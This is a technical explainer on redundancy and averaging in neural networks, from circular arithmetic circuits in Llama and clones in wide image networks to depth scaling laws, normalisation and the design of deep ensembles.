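Circles also appear in large language models. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to add numbers and to answer questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months in a circle, but it answers the question by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around the circle.

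The researchers confirmed this by transferring internal states between prompts. When they copied the relevant part of the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, and when they copied in the opposite direction, it tended to answer 14. Even when the model named the wrong month, the transfer often showed that it had computed the sum correctly. The model used the same mechanism for weekdays and hours, so it lacks the backup that separate circuits for the four tasks might have provided.

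Llama represents a number on several circles with different periods. As Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains, 17 appears as 1 on a circle of period 2, 2 on a circle of period 5, 7 on a circle of period 10 and 17 on a circle of period 100. The model adds on all the circles in parallel. For 6 + 8, the circle of period 10 gives 4 and the circle of period 2 gives 0.

In principle, most of these circles are redundant, because a number's position on the circle of period 100 determines its position on all the smaller ones. But neighbouring numbers are so close together on the large circle that a small error would confuse them. The table shows this for the six periods that Feucht and colleagues found. The last column shows how much higher the right number would score than its neighbour if a circle were scored with a cosine, as in modular addition.

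| Period | Numbers from 1 to 100 at the same position | Angle between neighbours | Lead over a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 180° | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 72° | 0.691 |
| 10 | 10 | 36° | 0.191 |
| 20 | 5 | 18° | 0.049 |
| 50 | 2 | 7.2° | 0.008 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.6° | 0.002 |

Circles with short periods separate neighbouring numbers well, but a circle of period 10 puts 14, 24 and 34 at the same point. Circles with long periods locate a number roughly. For 47 + 38, if the circle of period 100 is accurate only to within about 3, it narrows the sum to between 82 and 88. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit, 5, which fits ten numbers up to 100 but only 85 in that range. Neither circle identifies the sum on its own, so in practice they are complementary.

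All six periods divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 fall at the same point on every circle. This fits an error in the transfer experiments, where copying a state that encoded 14 into an addition prompt also raised the probability of 114.

Feucht and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible in the layer where the model combines the two numbers, and found 28, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. Most of the new errors in the second case occurred when both numbers were large, possibly because the search had missed some neurons for the longer periods. The model therefore had no adequate backup for the 28 neurons, and addition depended little on the rest of the layer, which presumably serves other tasks.

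The 28 neurons fell into separate groups, one for each period. Within a group, the neurons responded to different inputs, and their outputs added up to an arrow pointing to the correct position on the circle. The group for period 2, for example, included one neuron that was active for an even number plus an odd one and another that was active for two even numbers. When the researchers removed only these two, probability shifted from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. This is direct evidence that the smallest circle adds precision that the larger ones lack. Goodfire still describes the need for the small circles as something of an open question.

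The model may also store the sum outside the circles. To change its answers by moving the state around the circles, the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. Feucht and colleagues take this as a sign that the circles alone may not fully override what later layers compute. Some information about the sum could therefore reach the output by another route, but removing the 28 neurons made the model less accurate, which suggests that such a route would not be enough on its own.

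## How error falls as networks grow wider and deeper

Besides removing parts of a network, researchers can look for averaging by training networks of many sizes and measuring how quickly the error falls as size increases. If larger networks average over more estimates, their error should fall at a predictable rate.

If n parts estimate the same quantity with independent errors of typical size s, the variance formula for averages gives their average a typical error of s/√n, or s × n^(−1/2). Going from 4 parts to 16 halves the error, from 0.5s to 0.25s.

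The loss falls faster than the deviation. The loss is lowest at the ideal output, where its slope is zero, so a small deviation d raises it in proportion to d². The excess loss is then proportional to s²/n, so going from 4 parts to 16 divides it by four. Researchers therefore look for power laws of the form n^(−a), with a = 1/2 for the deviation and a = 1 for the excess loss.

Finding the predicted exponent doesn't prove that a network averages, because other processes can produce the same curve. In the networks trained to square a number, for example, the error fell as 1/width even though most of the supposedly independent parts made very similar errors.

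### Clones in wide image networks

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, looked for independent estimates in the last hidden layer. They trained networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits and to classify the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They kept a random group of neurons in that layer, set the others to zero and measured the test error without retraining. They repeated this with 500 random groups of each size.

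Leaving the output weights unchanged makes this a stricter test than training a new classifier for each group. The output layer adds up the neurons' contributions, so keeping 100 of 512 neurons shrinks the logits to about a fifth of their original size. If they all shrink by roughly the same factor, the top answer stays the same but gets a lower probability.

Above a certain size, a random group did about as well as a whole network trained with a last layer of that size. Groups this large also classified nearly all the training images correctly. Doimo and colleagues call them clones.

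| Task | Neurons in the last layer | Approximate clone size | Clones that fit in the layer | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits | 512 | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 100 | 5 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 200 | 5 | 14 |

The intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of values needed to describe how the layer's activity varies between images. It is far smaller than the clone size, so different groups of neurons can carry the same information. The neurons within a clone are not copies of each other, though. Below the clone size, each added neuron reduces the error faster than averaging would, which suggests that it supplies something the others lack. The layer seems to contain clones that duplicate each other, each made up of complementary neurons.

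To test for duplication directly, Doimo and colleagues predicted the activity of every neuron in the layer from a weighted sum of the neurons in one group. Groups the size of a clone accounted for almost all of the variation, and the remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between neurons. If a group had missed a feature, such as the shape of an animal's ears, the errors would have been correlated across all the neurons that respond to that feature. Smaller groups did leave correlated errors.

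This is good evidence that clones carry the same information with independent noise. But the prediction errors compare one part of the layer with the rest, not with the right answers, so the clones may still share mistakes that averaging can't correct.

### What the width exponent shows

Doimo and colleagues also compared the test error of networks and clones with that of an ensemble of 20 of the widest networks (ten for the DenseNet, another type of image network). Above the clone size, the difference in error fell approximately as width^(−1/2). They take this as a sign that a wide network averages over its clones.

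The exponent is weaker evidence than it seems, because it describes classification error, which need not fall in proportion to the deviation. Noise mainly affects close calls, correcting some wrong answers and spoiling some right ones. Suppose 1% of images are narrowly right, 0.8% are narrowly wrong, and noise flips a quarter of each. The error rises by 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 percentage points. If the noise halves, the range of close calls also halves, and might then contain 0.475% of images on the right side and 0.425% on the wrong side. Flipping a quarter of each would raise the error by only 0.0125 points, a quarter of the earlier rise. So in this example, if averaging shrinks the noise as width^(−1/2), the added error would fall as width^(−1).

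Doimo and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Geiger and colleagues of an exponent of −1 for networks trained without weight decay to classify digits as odd or even. Averaging might therefore be compatible with either exponent, depending on how many images lie near the decision boundary on each side.

The exponent also depends on which final error we subtract. The DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 91.6% to 93.9%, 95.1%, 95.7% and 96.0% as its width doubled four times. Each doubling gained about half as much as the one before, which fits an error that falls as width^(−1) towards 3.7%. If we subtract 3.3% instead, the last doubling cuts the excess error from 1.0 to 0.7 points, which fits width^(−1/2). An ensemble may well have a lower error than a single network of unlimited width, so subtracting the ensemble's error could make the decline look slower than it is.

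The range of sizes is also narrow. For CIFAR-10, the groups above the clone size have about 100 to 512 neurons, a factor of five, and many curves look like power laws over such a short range.

### When clones form

Clones appeared only when the network fitted its training data almost perfectly and was trained with weight decay. On ImageNet, even a network with 8,192 neurons in its last layer misclassified about 8% of the training images, and it had no clones. Half of those neurons were not enough to reconstruct the rest. On CIFAR-10, the same type of network had clones when trained with weight decay but none without it. Without weight decay, its prediction errors also remained strongly correlated throughout training.

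In both cases without clones, the error of random groups fell faster than width^(−1/2). Doimo and colleagues say that the groups must still be correlated, but correlation between estimates normally makes averaging less useful. The faster decline seems more consistent with complementary neurons, each of which adds something new.

The width of the earlier layers matters too. Doimo's doctoral thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), describes a network whose test error stayed about the same when only the last layer was widened. When he widened the earlier layers of a DenseNet and kept the last layer at 128 neurons, the error fell and 16 neurons were enough to form a clone, compared with about 350 in the ordinary DenseNet. So clones reflect surplus capacity in the whole network, and widening only the last layer isn't enough to produce them.

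In the CIFAR-10 network, the clones formed in two phases. Over the first 160 passes through the data, the correlations between the prediction errors gradually fell, and the full network reached zero training error. Over the next 20 passes, the training error of random groups of 64 neurons fell from about 4% to 0.5%, and that of random groups of 128 and 256 reached zero. During this second phase, the full network's test error fell from 4.8% to 3.9%. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding drop was from 19.4% to 17.6%.

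The new clones could have caused this late improvement, but the training schedule also reduced the size of each weight update by about three quarters between the 160th and 180th pass. Smaller updates often reduce test error by themselves, so we can't tell from the timing how much each contributed.

An experiment in the thesis gives more direct evidence by separating variance from bias, the error that remains after averaging over many training runs. Doimo trained 20 networks at each width on subsets of the CIFAR images. In one type of network, the variance peaked at a width of 32 for CIFAR-10 and 64 for CIFAR-100, then fell as the networks grew wider. Clones appeared at about twice these widths. Averaging would produce this fall in variance, but it can't explain why the bias also fell with width.

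### The 1/depth law

A similar argument applies to depth if each layer estimates the same overall change to the network's state. Suppose the ideal change is t and there are ℓ layers. Layer k adds (t + eₖ)/ℓ, where eₖ is its own error. The total is

t + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_ℓ)/ℓ

If the errors from ℓ layers are independent and each has typical size s, their average has typical size s/√ℓ. The loss is quadratic in this deviation, so the excess loss is proportional to 1/ℓ. With s = 1, a network with 16 layers has a typical deviation of 0.25 and a squared deviation of 0.0625. With 64 layers, these fall to 0.125 and 0.0156.

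Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues argue in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (ICML 2026) that averaging across layers roughly describes how language models use depth. They compare this with two other ways of using depth. In one, each layer builds more abstract information from the previous layer's results. In the other, the layers approximate a smooth process in small steps, which get smaller as the network gets deeper.

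They first measured how far each layer turned the state in the Pythia models. In the 24-layer model, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90°, while the middle ones each turned it by about 26°. This pattern held for 99.6% of about 2 million words and word fragments. Most of the exceptions they checked came at the start of a document. In deeper models, the middle layers made smaller changes, roughly in proportion to 1/depth. Results for Qwen 2.5 and OPT models were similar, although the last few layers of OPT seemed to behave differently.

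In deeper models, the changes from one layer to the next became smaller throughout the middle of the network. If extra layers mainly added more abstract stages, one would instead expect the early layers to resemble those of a shallower model, with the new stages after them. The smaller changes could mean either that the layers are averaging or that they are taking smaller steps along a smooth path.

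Liu and colleagues favour averaging partly because successive layers changed the state in quite different directions, whereas neighbouring steps along a smooth path should be similar. But averaging should also make updates somewhat similar, because every layer adds the same useful change. Neighbouring updates should be about 60° apart if that change is as large as each layer's independent error, and about 84° apart if it is a third as large. Updates at nearly right angles would mean that each layer contributes mostly noise, or that the layers do different jobs.

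### Fitting the losses of real models

To measure the effect of depth on loss, Liu and colleagues used results reconstructed from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted

loss = A/m^a + B/ℓ^b + C/D^c + L₀

where m is the width, ℓ the depth, D the amount of training text and L₀ the loss that no model can avoid. After leaving out the 40 results with the highest losses, which came mostly from early in training, they had 203 data points for seven unknowns.

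The depth exponent b was 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 without the first and last layers, which behaved differently. The fitted formula had an average error of 0.4% and was about as accurate on results held out from the fit.

The formula can predict the total loss accurately without correctly separating the effects of width and depth. Wider Chinchilla models also tend to be deeper, with depth growing roughly as m^0.67. Along this trend, a depth term of ℓ^(−1.2) is proportional to about m^(−0.8), which is hard to distinguish from the fitted width term, m^(−0.98). The fit therefore has to rely on models that depart from the trend to separate the two terms. The size of the uncertainty is also unclear. Refitting to randomly resampled data gave an average depth exponent of 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02, much less than the ±0.3 of the original estimate.

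The width exponent also shows why a mechanism can't be inferred from an exponent. It is close to 1, like the depth exponent, but Liu and colleagues attribute the width term to the limited number of features a narrow layer can represent, not to averaging.

The number of parameters is roughly proportional to m²ℓ for width m and depth ℓ. If both exponents are 1, the best use of a larger parameter budget is therefore to increase width and depth by the same factor. Doubling both takes eight times the parameters and halves the width and depth terms, so these terms fall as the number of parameters to the power −1/3. The Chinchilla study found a similar exponent of −0.34.

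### Small networks with a known target

Liu and colleagues used small networks to test how the depth exponent depends on the kind of target. They trained "student" networks with 6 to 48 residual layers to imitate a "teacher" with 128. All the networks had the same width and no attention, so the students' limitations came from their depth and training.

In one version, every layer of the teacher had the same weights, so the teacher's state followed a smooth path. The student could approximate this path in ℓ steps of length 1/ℓ, each with an error proportional to 1/ℓ². If the errors are independent, their sum is proportional to √ℓ/ℓ², or ℓ^(−3/2), and the loss falls as 1/ℓ³. The students approached this exponent of 3 once they were well trained.

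In the other version, each teacher layer had different random weights, so the teacher's path resembled a random walk. A shallower student doesn't have enough layers to reproduce each random turn, so it can't follow the path closely by taking smaller steps. The exponent stayed near 1. Liu and colleagues conclude that each student layer approximated the whole transformation and the network averaged the results.

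They also replaced each layer with a two-stage block that should follow smooth paths more accurately. The exponent rose to about 4 with the smooth teacher but stayed near 1 with the random one. This is evidence that the two targets led the students to use depth differently.

However, an exponent near 1 did not always mean averaging. Students of the smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1 early in training, and kept it for much longer if the teacher gave most of the probability to a single answer. At that stage, the main problem was that each layer had not yet learned its step accurately, not that the steps were too large.

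### Different jobs, the same curve

Liu and colleagues' own analysis of incomplete training shows that layers don't have to duplicate each other for the 1/depth law to hold. Suppose each of ℓ layers performs a different step of a calculation, with an independent error of size 1/ℓ. Because the errors are independent, they partly cancel and add up to about √ℓ/ℓ, or 1/√ℓ, so the loss falls as 1/ℓ. With 100 layers that are each off by 0.01, for example, the typical total error is 0.1.

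Liu and colleagues think this is unlikely in language models, because a well-trained network that follows a smooth path should have an exponent of 3. But their fit includes a loss from limited training data, so the models still had more to learn. Text also often has one obvious next word, the kind of target that slowed learning in the small networks. The exponent of 1.2 is therefore stronger evidence against a fully learned smooth process than against an imperfectly learned one.

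Removing some of the middle layers and increasing the contributions of the rest to compensate could help separate the explanations. If the layers average estimates of the same change, keeping 10 of 20 layers and doubling their contributions should roughly preserve that change, with more noise. If the layers perform different steps, doubling half of them wouldn't replace the missing ones. The result might still be hard to interpret because later layers would also receive altered inputs, but the prediction is more specific than one about how loss changes with depth.

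Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same curve and the same changes of state. They also suggest that layers may form groups with different functions, with averaging only within each group. The groups would then be complementary even if the layers within them were duplicates. If a deeper model had the same groups with more layers in each, its loss would still fall as 1/depth.

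One experiment used the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should complete with "Seattle". Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" made the model fail. The experiment then restored the model's original state at one layer and one word at a time. In the 36-layer Pythia-12B, this recovered the answer at the words for the landmark in an earlier group of layers and at "downtown" in a later group.

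The experiment is better evidence for separate stages than for averaging within them. The state after a layer contains the sum of everything earlier layers added, so restoring it can work at many successive layers even if only one of them retrieved the fact. The experiment also used only one prompt, and even without the noise, the five smaller Pythia models gave "Seattle" too little probability for the test to be informative.

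### Normalisation and weak deep layers

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, have a different explanation for why deep layers do so little. They attribute it to the point at which a model normalises its state, which means rescaling it to a standard size. Most current language models normalise the input to each layer but add the layer's output to the original state, a design called Pre-LN. Older models used Post-LN, which normalises the state after each addition:

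Pre-LN: new state = x + f(normalised x)
Post-LN: new state = normalised (x + f(x))

Under Pre-LN, the state can keep growing while each layer receives an input of the same size. Suppose the state starts with size 1 and each layer adds a change of size 1 at right angles to it. After three layers the state has size 2, so the fourth layer changes it by 50% and turns it by 27°. After 99 layers the state has size 10, so the next layer changes it by 10% and turns it by 6°. Sun and colleagues prove under simplifying assumptions that the state's variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. With exponential growth, very deep layers pass on the state almost unchanged.

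Sun and colleagues deleted single layers from several models and found that Pre-LN models depended little on many of their deep layers. In BERT-Large, which uses Post-LN, the early layers were more dispensable than the later ones. Because these models differ in many other ways, they also trained two language models with 130 million parameters that differed only in normalisation, and found the same contrast.

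This controlled comparison is good evidence that normalisation influences which layers are removable. It doesn't rule out averaging, since small changes to a growing state could still be noisy estimates of the same thing. But if later layers contribute less than earlier ones, doubling the depth less than doubles the number of equally useful estimates, and simple averaging would make the loss fall more slowly than 1/depth.

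Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input to layer k by 1/√k. For example, it halves the input to layer 4 and divides the input to layer 25 by five. This should slow the growth of the state and so give later layers more influence. They report lower losses than with existing methods in models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters.

LayerNorm Scaling may not have the intended effect, because it also shrinks what later layers receive. In the example above, if a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, the 100th layer adds only 0.1 to a state of size 2.5, a change of 4%, compared with 10% without the scaling. Unless the weights adapt, the scaling makes deep layers more influential only if the state would otherwise grow much faster than in this example.

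### Do the changes make deep layers more useful?

In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) tested LayerNorm Scaling independently. They also tested MIDAS and LIDAS, two methods that make a model deeper during training. Both start with a few layers and repeatedly insert copies of layers from the middle of the network, much as Net2Net copied neurons to widen a network. The copies are identical at first but can diverge as training continues. The table shows the results for 24-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters.

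| Training method | Loss on new text | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full depth from the start | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% |
| Grown with MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| Grown with LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

LayerNorm Scaling slightly reduced the loss in a smaller model, from 2.18 to 2.16, but not in this one. It had mixed effects on reasoning and did not make deep layers more important. When Kapl and colleagues trained small adapters to read predictions from the state after each layer, the scaled model reached its best performance at an even earlier layer than the ordinary one. The scaled model also scored lower on another measure of how much computation took place in the later layers.

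Growing the model made its later layers more important. On one reasoning task, the ordinary model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also harmed the grown models more. The architecture was otherwise the same, so how much deep layers contribute depends on the training method as well as on Pre-LN.

The grown models also developed a repeating pattern. Swapping four-layer blocks in the middle did much less damage than in the ordinary model, but reversing the order of four consecutive layers did more damage. The blocks seem to do similar work, while the layers within each block have different roles. This could be duplication between blocks, although Kapl and colleagues compare it to a network that applies the same computation repeatedly, which would mean that each block refines the previous block's output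 rather than contributing to an average.

Better use of depth improved reasoning but did not reduce the loss on new text. A plot of loss against depth may therefore not show large differences in how models use their layers.

Other attempts to change the normalisation have had mixed results. *Mix-LN* (2024) used Post-LN in the early layers and Pre-LN in the later ones, and reported better results than either design alone, but training became unstable above 7 billion parameters. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) changed the residual connection in Post-LN models to keep the training signal from fading. They report lower losses than Pre-LN at every depth from 64 to 1,024 layers. That would show that the design affects how much a model gains from depth, but it would not show whether the gain comes from averaging or from layers doing different work.

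In *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes another design, Pre-LN models stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512. Models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, and tuning the size of the weight updates for each depth did not prevent this. Averaging more independent estimates of equal quality should never increase the error, so the extra layers at these depths must be making the existing estimates worse or the network harder to train.

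## How deliberately built ensembles differ from internal redundancy

Ablations and error curves give only indirect evidence that a network averages over its parts. An ensemble is deliberately built to average over its members, and researchers can measure each member's mistakes separately.

### Building a deep ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, described the method that is now standard. They train several networks of the same design, each from different random starting weights and on the whole training set in a different random order, then average the probabilities the networks give to each answer.

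They also tried training each member on its own random resample of the data, a common way to make decision trees differ, but the results got worse. If we draw N examples with replacement from a set of N, we get only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each member has less to learn from. Different starting weights and a different order of examples were enough to make the members differ.

On ImageNet, the ensemble improved with every member they added:

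| Members | Classification error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

The second ensemble member reduced the error by 1.7 percentage points, and the next eight together reduced it by only 1.8. Every member adds the same amount of computation and storage, so people often stop at five, according to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026).

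The disagreement between an ensemble's members also provides information that a single network's output lacks. Suppose ten members give a picture an average probability of 50% for "cat". If each of them gives 50%, the picture is probably ambiguous. If five give 95% and five give 5%, the picture may be clear, but the training data was not enough to determine how to classify pictures like it.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares each member's probabilities with the ensemble's. This divergence is zero for the first group of ten and 0.49 per member for the second. The entropy of the average prediction, a common measure of total uncertainty, is 0.69 for both groups. In the second group, 0.20 of it comes from the members' own uncertainty and 0.49 from their disagreement.

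To test whether this uncertainty is useful, they trained ensembles on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. Networks often give confident answers to inputs unlike anything in their training data, but the ensembles became less confident about the letters as they gained members. The members disagreed more about letters that looked unlike any digit, and agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Members trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

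### Why separate starting weights matter

Training an ensemble would take much less computation if we could train one network and make the other members by changing it slightly. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan tested this on image networks in *Deep Ensembles* (2019). They made variants of a trained network by moving its weights in a random direction, switching off random neurons, or drawing new weights from one of two kinds of Gaussian distribution fitted to the weights from the last stages of training. They compared these variants with networks trained from different starting weights.

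The weights of separately trained networks were almost unrelated, but this is weak evidence that the networks behave differently, because reordering the neurons in a layer changes the list of weights without changing any output. Fort and colleagues therefore also measured the proportion of test images that two networks labelled differently. They divided it by the error rate, since inaccurate networks have more room to disagree. For example, two networks that are each 90% accurate and disagree on 9% of images score 0.9. With ten classes and unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on about 19% and score 1.9.

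Separately trained networks combined accuracy and disagreement better than any of the four kinds of variant. A variant could be accurate or very different from the original, but achieving both was hard. The advantage of separate training was larger on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so it seems to grow with the difficulty of the task and the power of the network.

One of the four methods, switching off random neurons, is an ablation. When the researchers mapped the predictions of a small network, its ablated versions stayed close to the original and did not overlap with networks trained from other starting weights. So although a network that tolerates the loss of many random neurons contains a huge number of working subnetworks, their mistakes are probably too similar for averaging their predictions to help much.

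Fort and colleagues attribute the difference to the many separate solutions that training can reach. Along a straight line between the weights of two trained networks, the loss rises in the middle. Earlier researchers had found curved paths between solutions along which the loss stays low, so the solutions are not completely isolated. But networks along such a path still seem to make considerably different predictions, even though their losses are almost the same.

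### Learning different features

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) suggests that networks with the same design and training data make different mistakes because each learns only some of the features that can be used to classify inputs. Under this explanation, most inputs contain several such features, any one of which is enough to classify them.

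Suppose that 80% of car pictures show both wheels and windows, 10% show only wheels and 10% show only windows. A network that happens to learn about wheels first can classify 90% of the pictures. These pictures then contribute little to the loss, so little remains to make the network learn about windows. It can memorise accidental details of the remaining training pictures, but its accuracy on new pictures stays at 90%.

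A second network, with different starting weights, may learn about windows instead. If each network gives strong evidence when it detects its feature and almost none otherwise, the average of the two recognises every car. If each network is equally likely to learn either feature, the chance that M networks all learn the same one is 2 × (1/2)^M. The expected error is then 10% times this chance:

| Networks averaged | Chance that all learned the same feature | Expected error |
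|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.02% |

In this example, each extra network improves accuracy by half as much as the one before. The ImageNet gains reported by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues roughly followed this pattern at first, with 1.7 points for the second member, 0.75 for the third and 0.38 for the fourth. However, averaging partly independent errors also produces shrinking gains, so this pattern is not strong evidence for the theory. Ten separately trained ResNet-34 networks provide more direct support, because they used different features to recognise cars.

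On this account, an ensemble does more than average out noise, because its members can correct each other's consistent mistakes. Copies inside a single network could not do this. If the network never learned about windows, all the copies in its last layer would miss the same cars, even if their noise was independent.

A single network learns more than the example suggests. Allen-Zhu and Li cite evidence that most channels (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image) in a residual network respond to different features. A single network may therefore contain many complementary parts and still miss features that another network would learn.

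### Training the average

Allen-Zhu and Li claim that training several networks together to make their average as accurate as possible loses the benefit of averaging. In the car example, once one of two jointly trained networks has learned about wheels, the average gets 90% of the pictures right. The remaining training signal is then weak for both networks, so both may fail to learn about windows. When the networks train separately, the second receives the full signal regardless of what the first has learned.

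*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) identifies another problem, which is that jointly trained members can appear more diverse without improving the ensemble's prediction. If the true value is 10 and two members both predict 11, their average has a squared error of 1 and they don't disagree. Adding 5 to the first prediction and subtracting 5 from the second gives 16 and 6. The average is still 11, so its squared error is still 1, but the members' squared errors are now 36 and 16, or 26 on average, and their disagreement, measured by variance, is 25.

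Under Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, the ensemble's squared error is the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, which is 26 − 25 = 1. The extra disagreement only cancels the extra error that came with it. Training on the average's error can't prevent this because the average hasn't changed. Training the members separately would penalise each one for being so far from 10.

The parts of an ordinary network always train jointly, so their contributions can differ even when they carry the same information. In the earlier example of two copied neurons, the contributions were 16.2 and −13.8, although both neurons carried identical information. Someone who compared only the contributions would find a great deal of diversity. So even if two parts of a network push an answer in different directions, averaging them won't necessarily reduce error.

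The following table compares a deep ensemble with the parts of an ordinary network:

| | Deep ensemble | Parts of one network |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Each member trains on its own errors | All parts train on the error of the final output |
| Inputs and layers | Members see the same inputs but share no layers | Parts usually share earlier layers, later layers or both |
| Diversity | Different starting weights lead to different mistakes | Parts may duplicate, complement or correct each other |
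| Combining outputs | A plain average or vote | Learned weights and non-linear steps |
| Working alone | Every member can do the whole task | Many parts need the rest of the network or a new output layer |
| Disagreement | Visible in the members' answers | Hidden unless researchers find a way to get an answer from each part |

Some networks fall between the two columns, such as the modular-addition network in which each circle produced its own answer to the whole task, although the circles were trained together. Researchers have also deliberately built intermediate designs, mainly to get the benefits of an ensemble with fewer computing resources.

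### Members that share most of their weights

Dropout switches off different random neurons at each training step, so we can think of it as training a vast number of subnetworks that share their weights. After training, we normally use the whole network. In Monte Carlo dropout, we instead keep switching off random neurons, run the network several times on the same input, and average the outputs.

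If dropout switches off too few neurons, the subnetworks are nearly identical, and if it switches off too many, each one is inaccurate. In Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' experiments on digits and letters, separately trained networks gave lower error than the same number of dropout runs. The dropout network also gave very confident predictions for some letters, even though it had been trained only on digits.

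Another design, MIMO (multi-input, multi-output), trains one network on several images at once. For example, given pictures of a cat, a lorry and a frog, it has to name each in a separate output. Information about the lorry doesn't help to identify the frog, so the network has to develop partly separate subnetworks. After training, the user copies one image into all the inputs and averages the outputs. The subnetworks share the same neurons, which limits how many can fit. *Virtual neural networks* (Hurtik, Vajgl and colleagues, 2026) reports that MIMO's designers found two or three subnetworks to be best.

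*TabM*, by Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko (2024), is a design for data in tables, such as records of house sales. A single network contains many ensemble members, each of which makes its own prediction for every row. The members share most of their weights but have a few of their own. Training scores each prediction separately rather than only their average. This avoids rewarding fake diversity, because a member that is 5 too high is penalised even if another is 5 too low.

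Sharing weights can remove most of the benefit of ensembling. Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads for Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, compared several designs on the same type of vision transformer. On ImageNet, a single network was right 80.7% of the time, MIMO 80.6% and Monte Carlo dropout 80.3%, while a deep ensemble of three networks reached 82.2%. On CIFAR-100, the single network scored 92.2%, MIMO 92.6% and the deep ensemble 93.5%.

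### Hydra Ensembles

Gabetni and colleagues proposed Hydra Ensembles, which starts with three copies of a trained transformer and removes a different set of attention heads from each, leaving an average of eight of the twelve heads per layer. They usually then train each copy a little more. They merge the copies into one model by averaging the weights of their ordinary neurons. The heads stay separate, so the merged model still produces three answers, which it averages.

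One method of choosing the heads uses gradients to estimate how much each head matters. The other removes heads one at a time and measures the effect on accuracy, on the detection of unfamiliar images, or on both. The table shows the ImageNet results for the second method. Detection is the chance that a model is more confident about a randomly chosen familiar image than about a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing would score 50%. The last two columns give the time to process the test images in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic.

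| Model | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Detection | 16-bit | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.7% | 0.71 | 84.4% | 23 s | 31 s |
| Deep ensemble of three | 82.2% | 0.65 | 85.5% | 69 s | 94 s |
| One pruned network | 80.2% | 0.77 | 85.7% | 13 s | 28 s |
| Hydra Ensemble of three | 80.9% | 0.74 | 86.3% | 25 s | 82 s |

The Hydra Ensemble was only slightly more accurate than the original network, and its cross-entropy was worse. It was generally best at detecting unfamiliar images, but a single pruned network also outperformed the deep ensemble at this, so most of the improvement came from choosing the right heads rather than from averaging. On CIFAR-100, the pruned network scored 89.8% on detection, against 89.4% for the Hydra Ensemble and 86.1% for the deep ensemble. The comparison favours the pruned models, because the researchers used examples of unfamiliar images to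 choose the heads, and the deep ensemble had no such help. They did test detection on different image collections from those used to choose the heads.

The Hydra Ensemble's speed depends on the hardware and the type of arithmetic. It took only 7% longer than a single network in 16-bit arithmetic, but more than two and a half times as long in 32-bit. It performs 46 billion multiplications and additions per image, compared with 18 billion for the single network and 53 billion for the deep ensemble. It therefore does only slightly less arithmetic than the deep ensemble, and most of its speed comes from running the members together efficiently. The timings used batches of only four images, and the advantage might shrink with larger batches that use more of the processor. The reduction in storage is more certain, because the Hydra Ensemble has 116 million parameters and the deep ensemble has 260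 million.

The researchers also tested where the diversity came from. Hydra members that had lost different heads disagreed on about 11% of familiar images and 48% of unfamiliar ones, not far below the 13% and 58% for a deep ensemble. When all three members had lost the same heads and differed only in the order of their training examples, they disagreed on 2% of familiar images and 13% of unfamiliar ones. Removing different heads can therefore produce quite different members from a single network, at least after further training.

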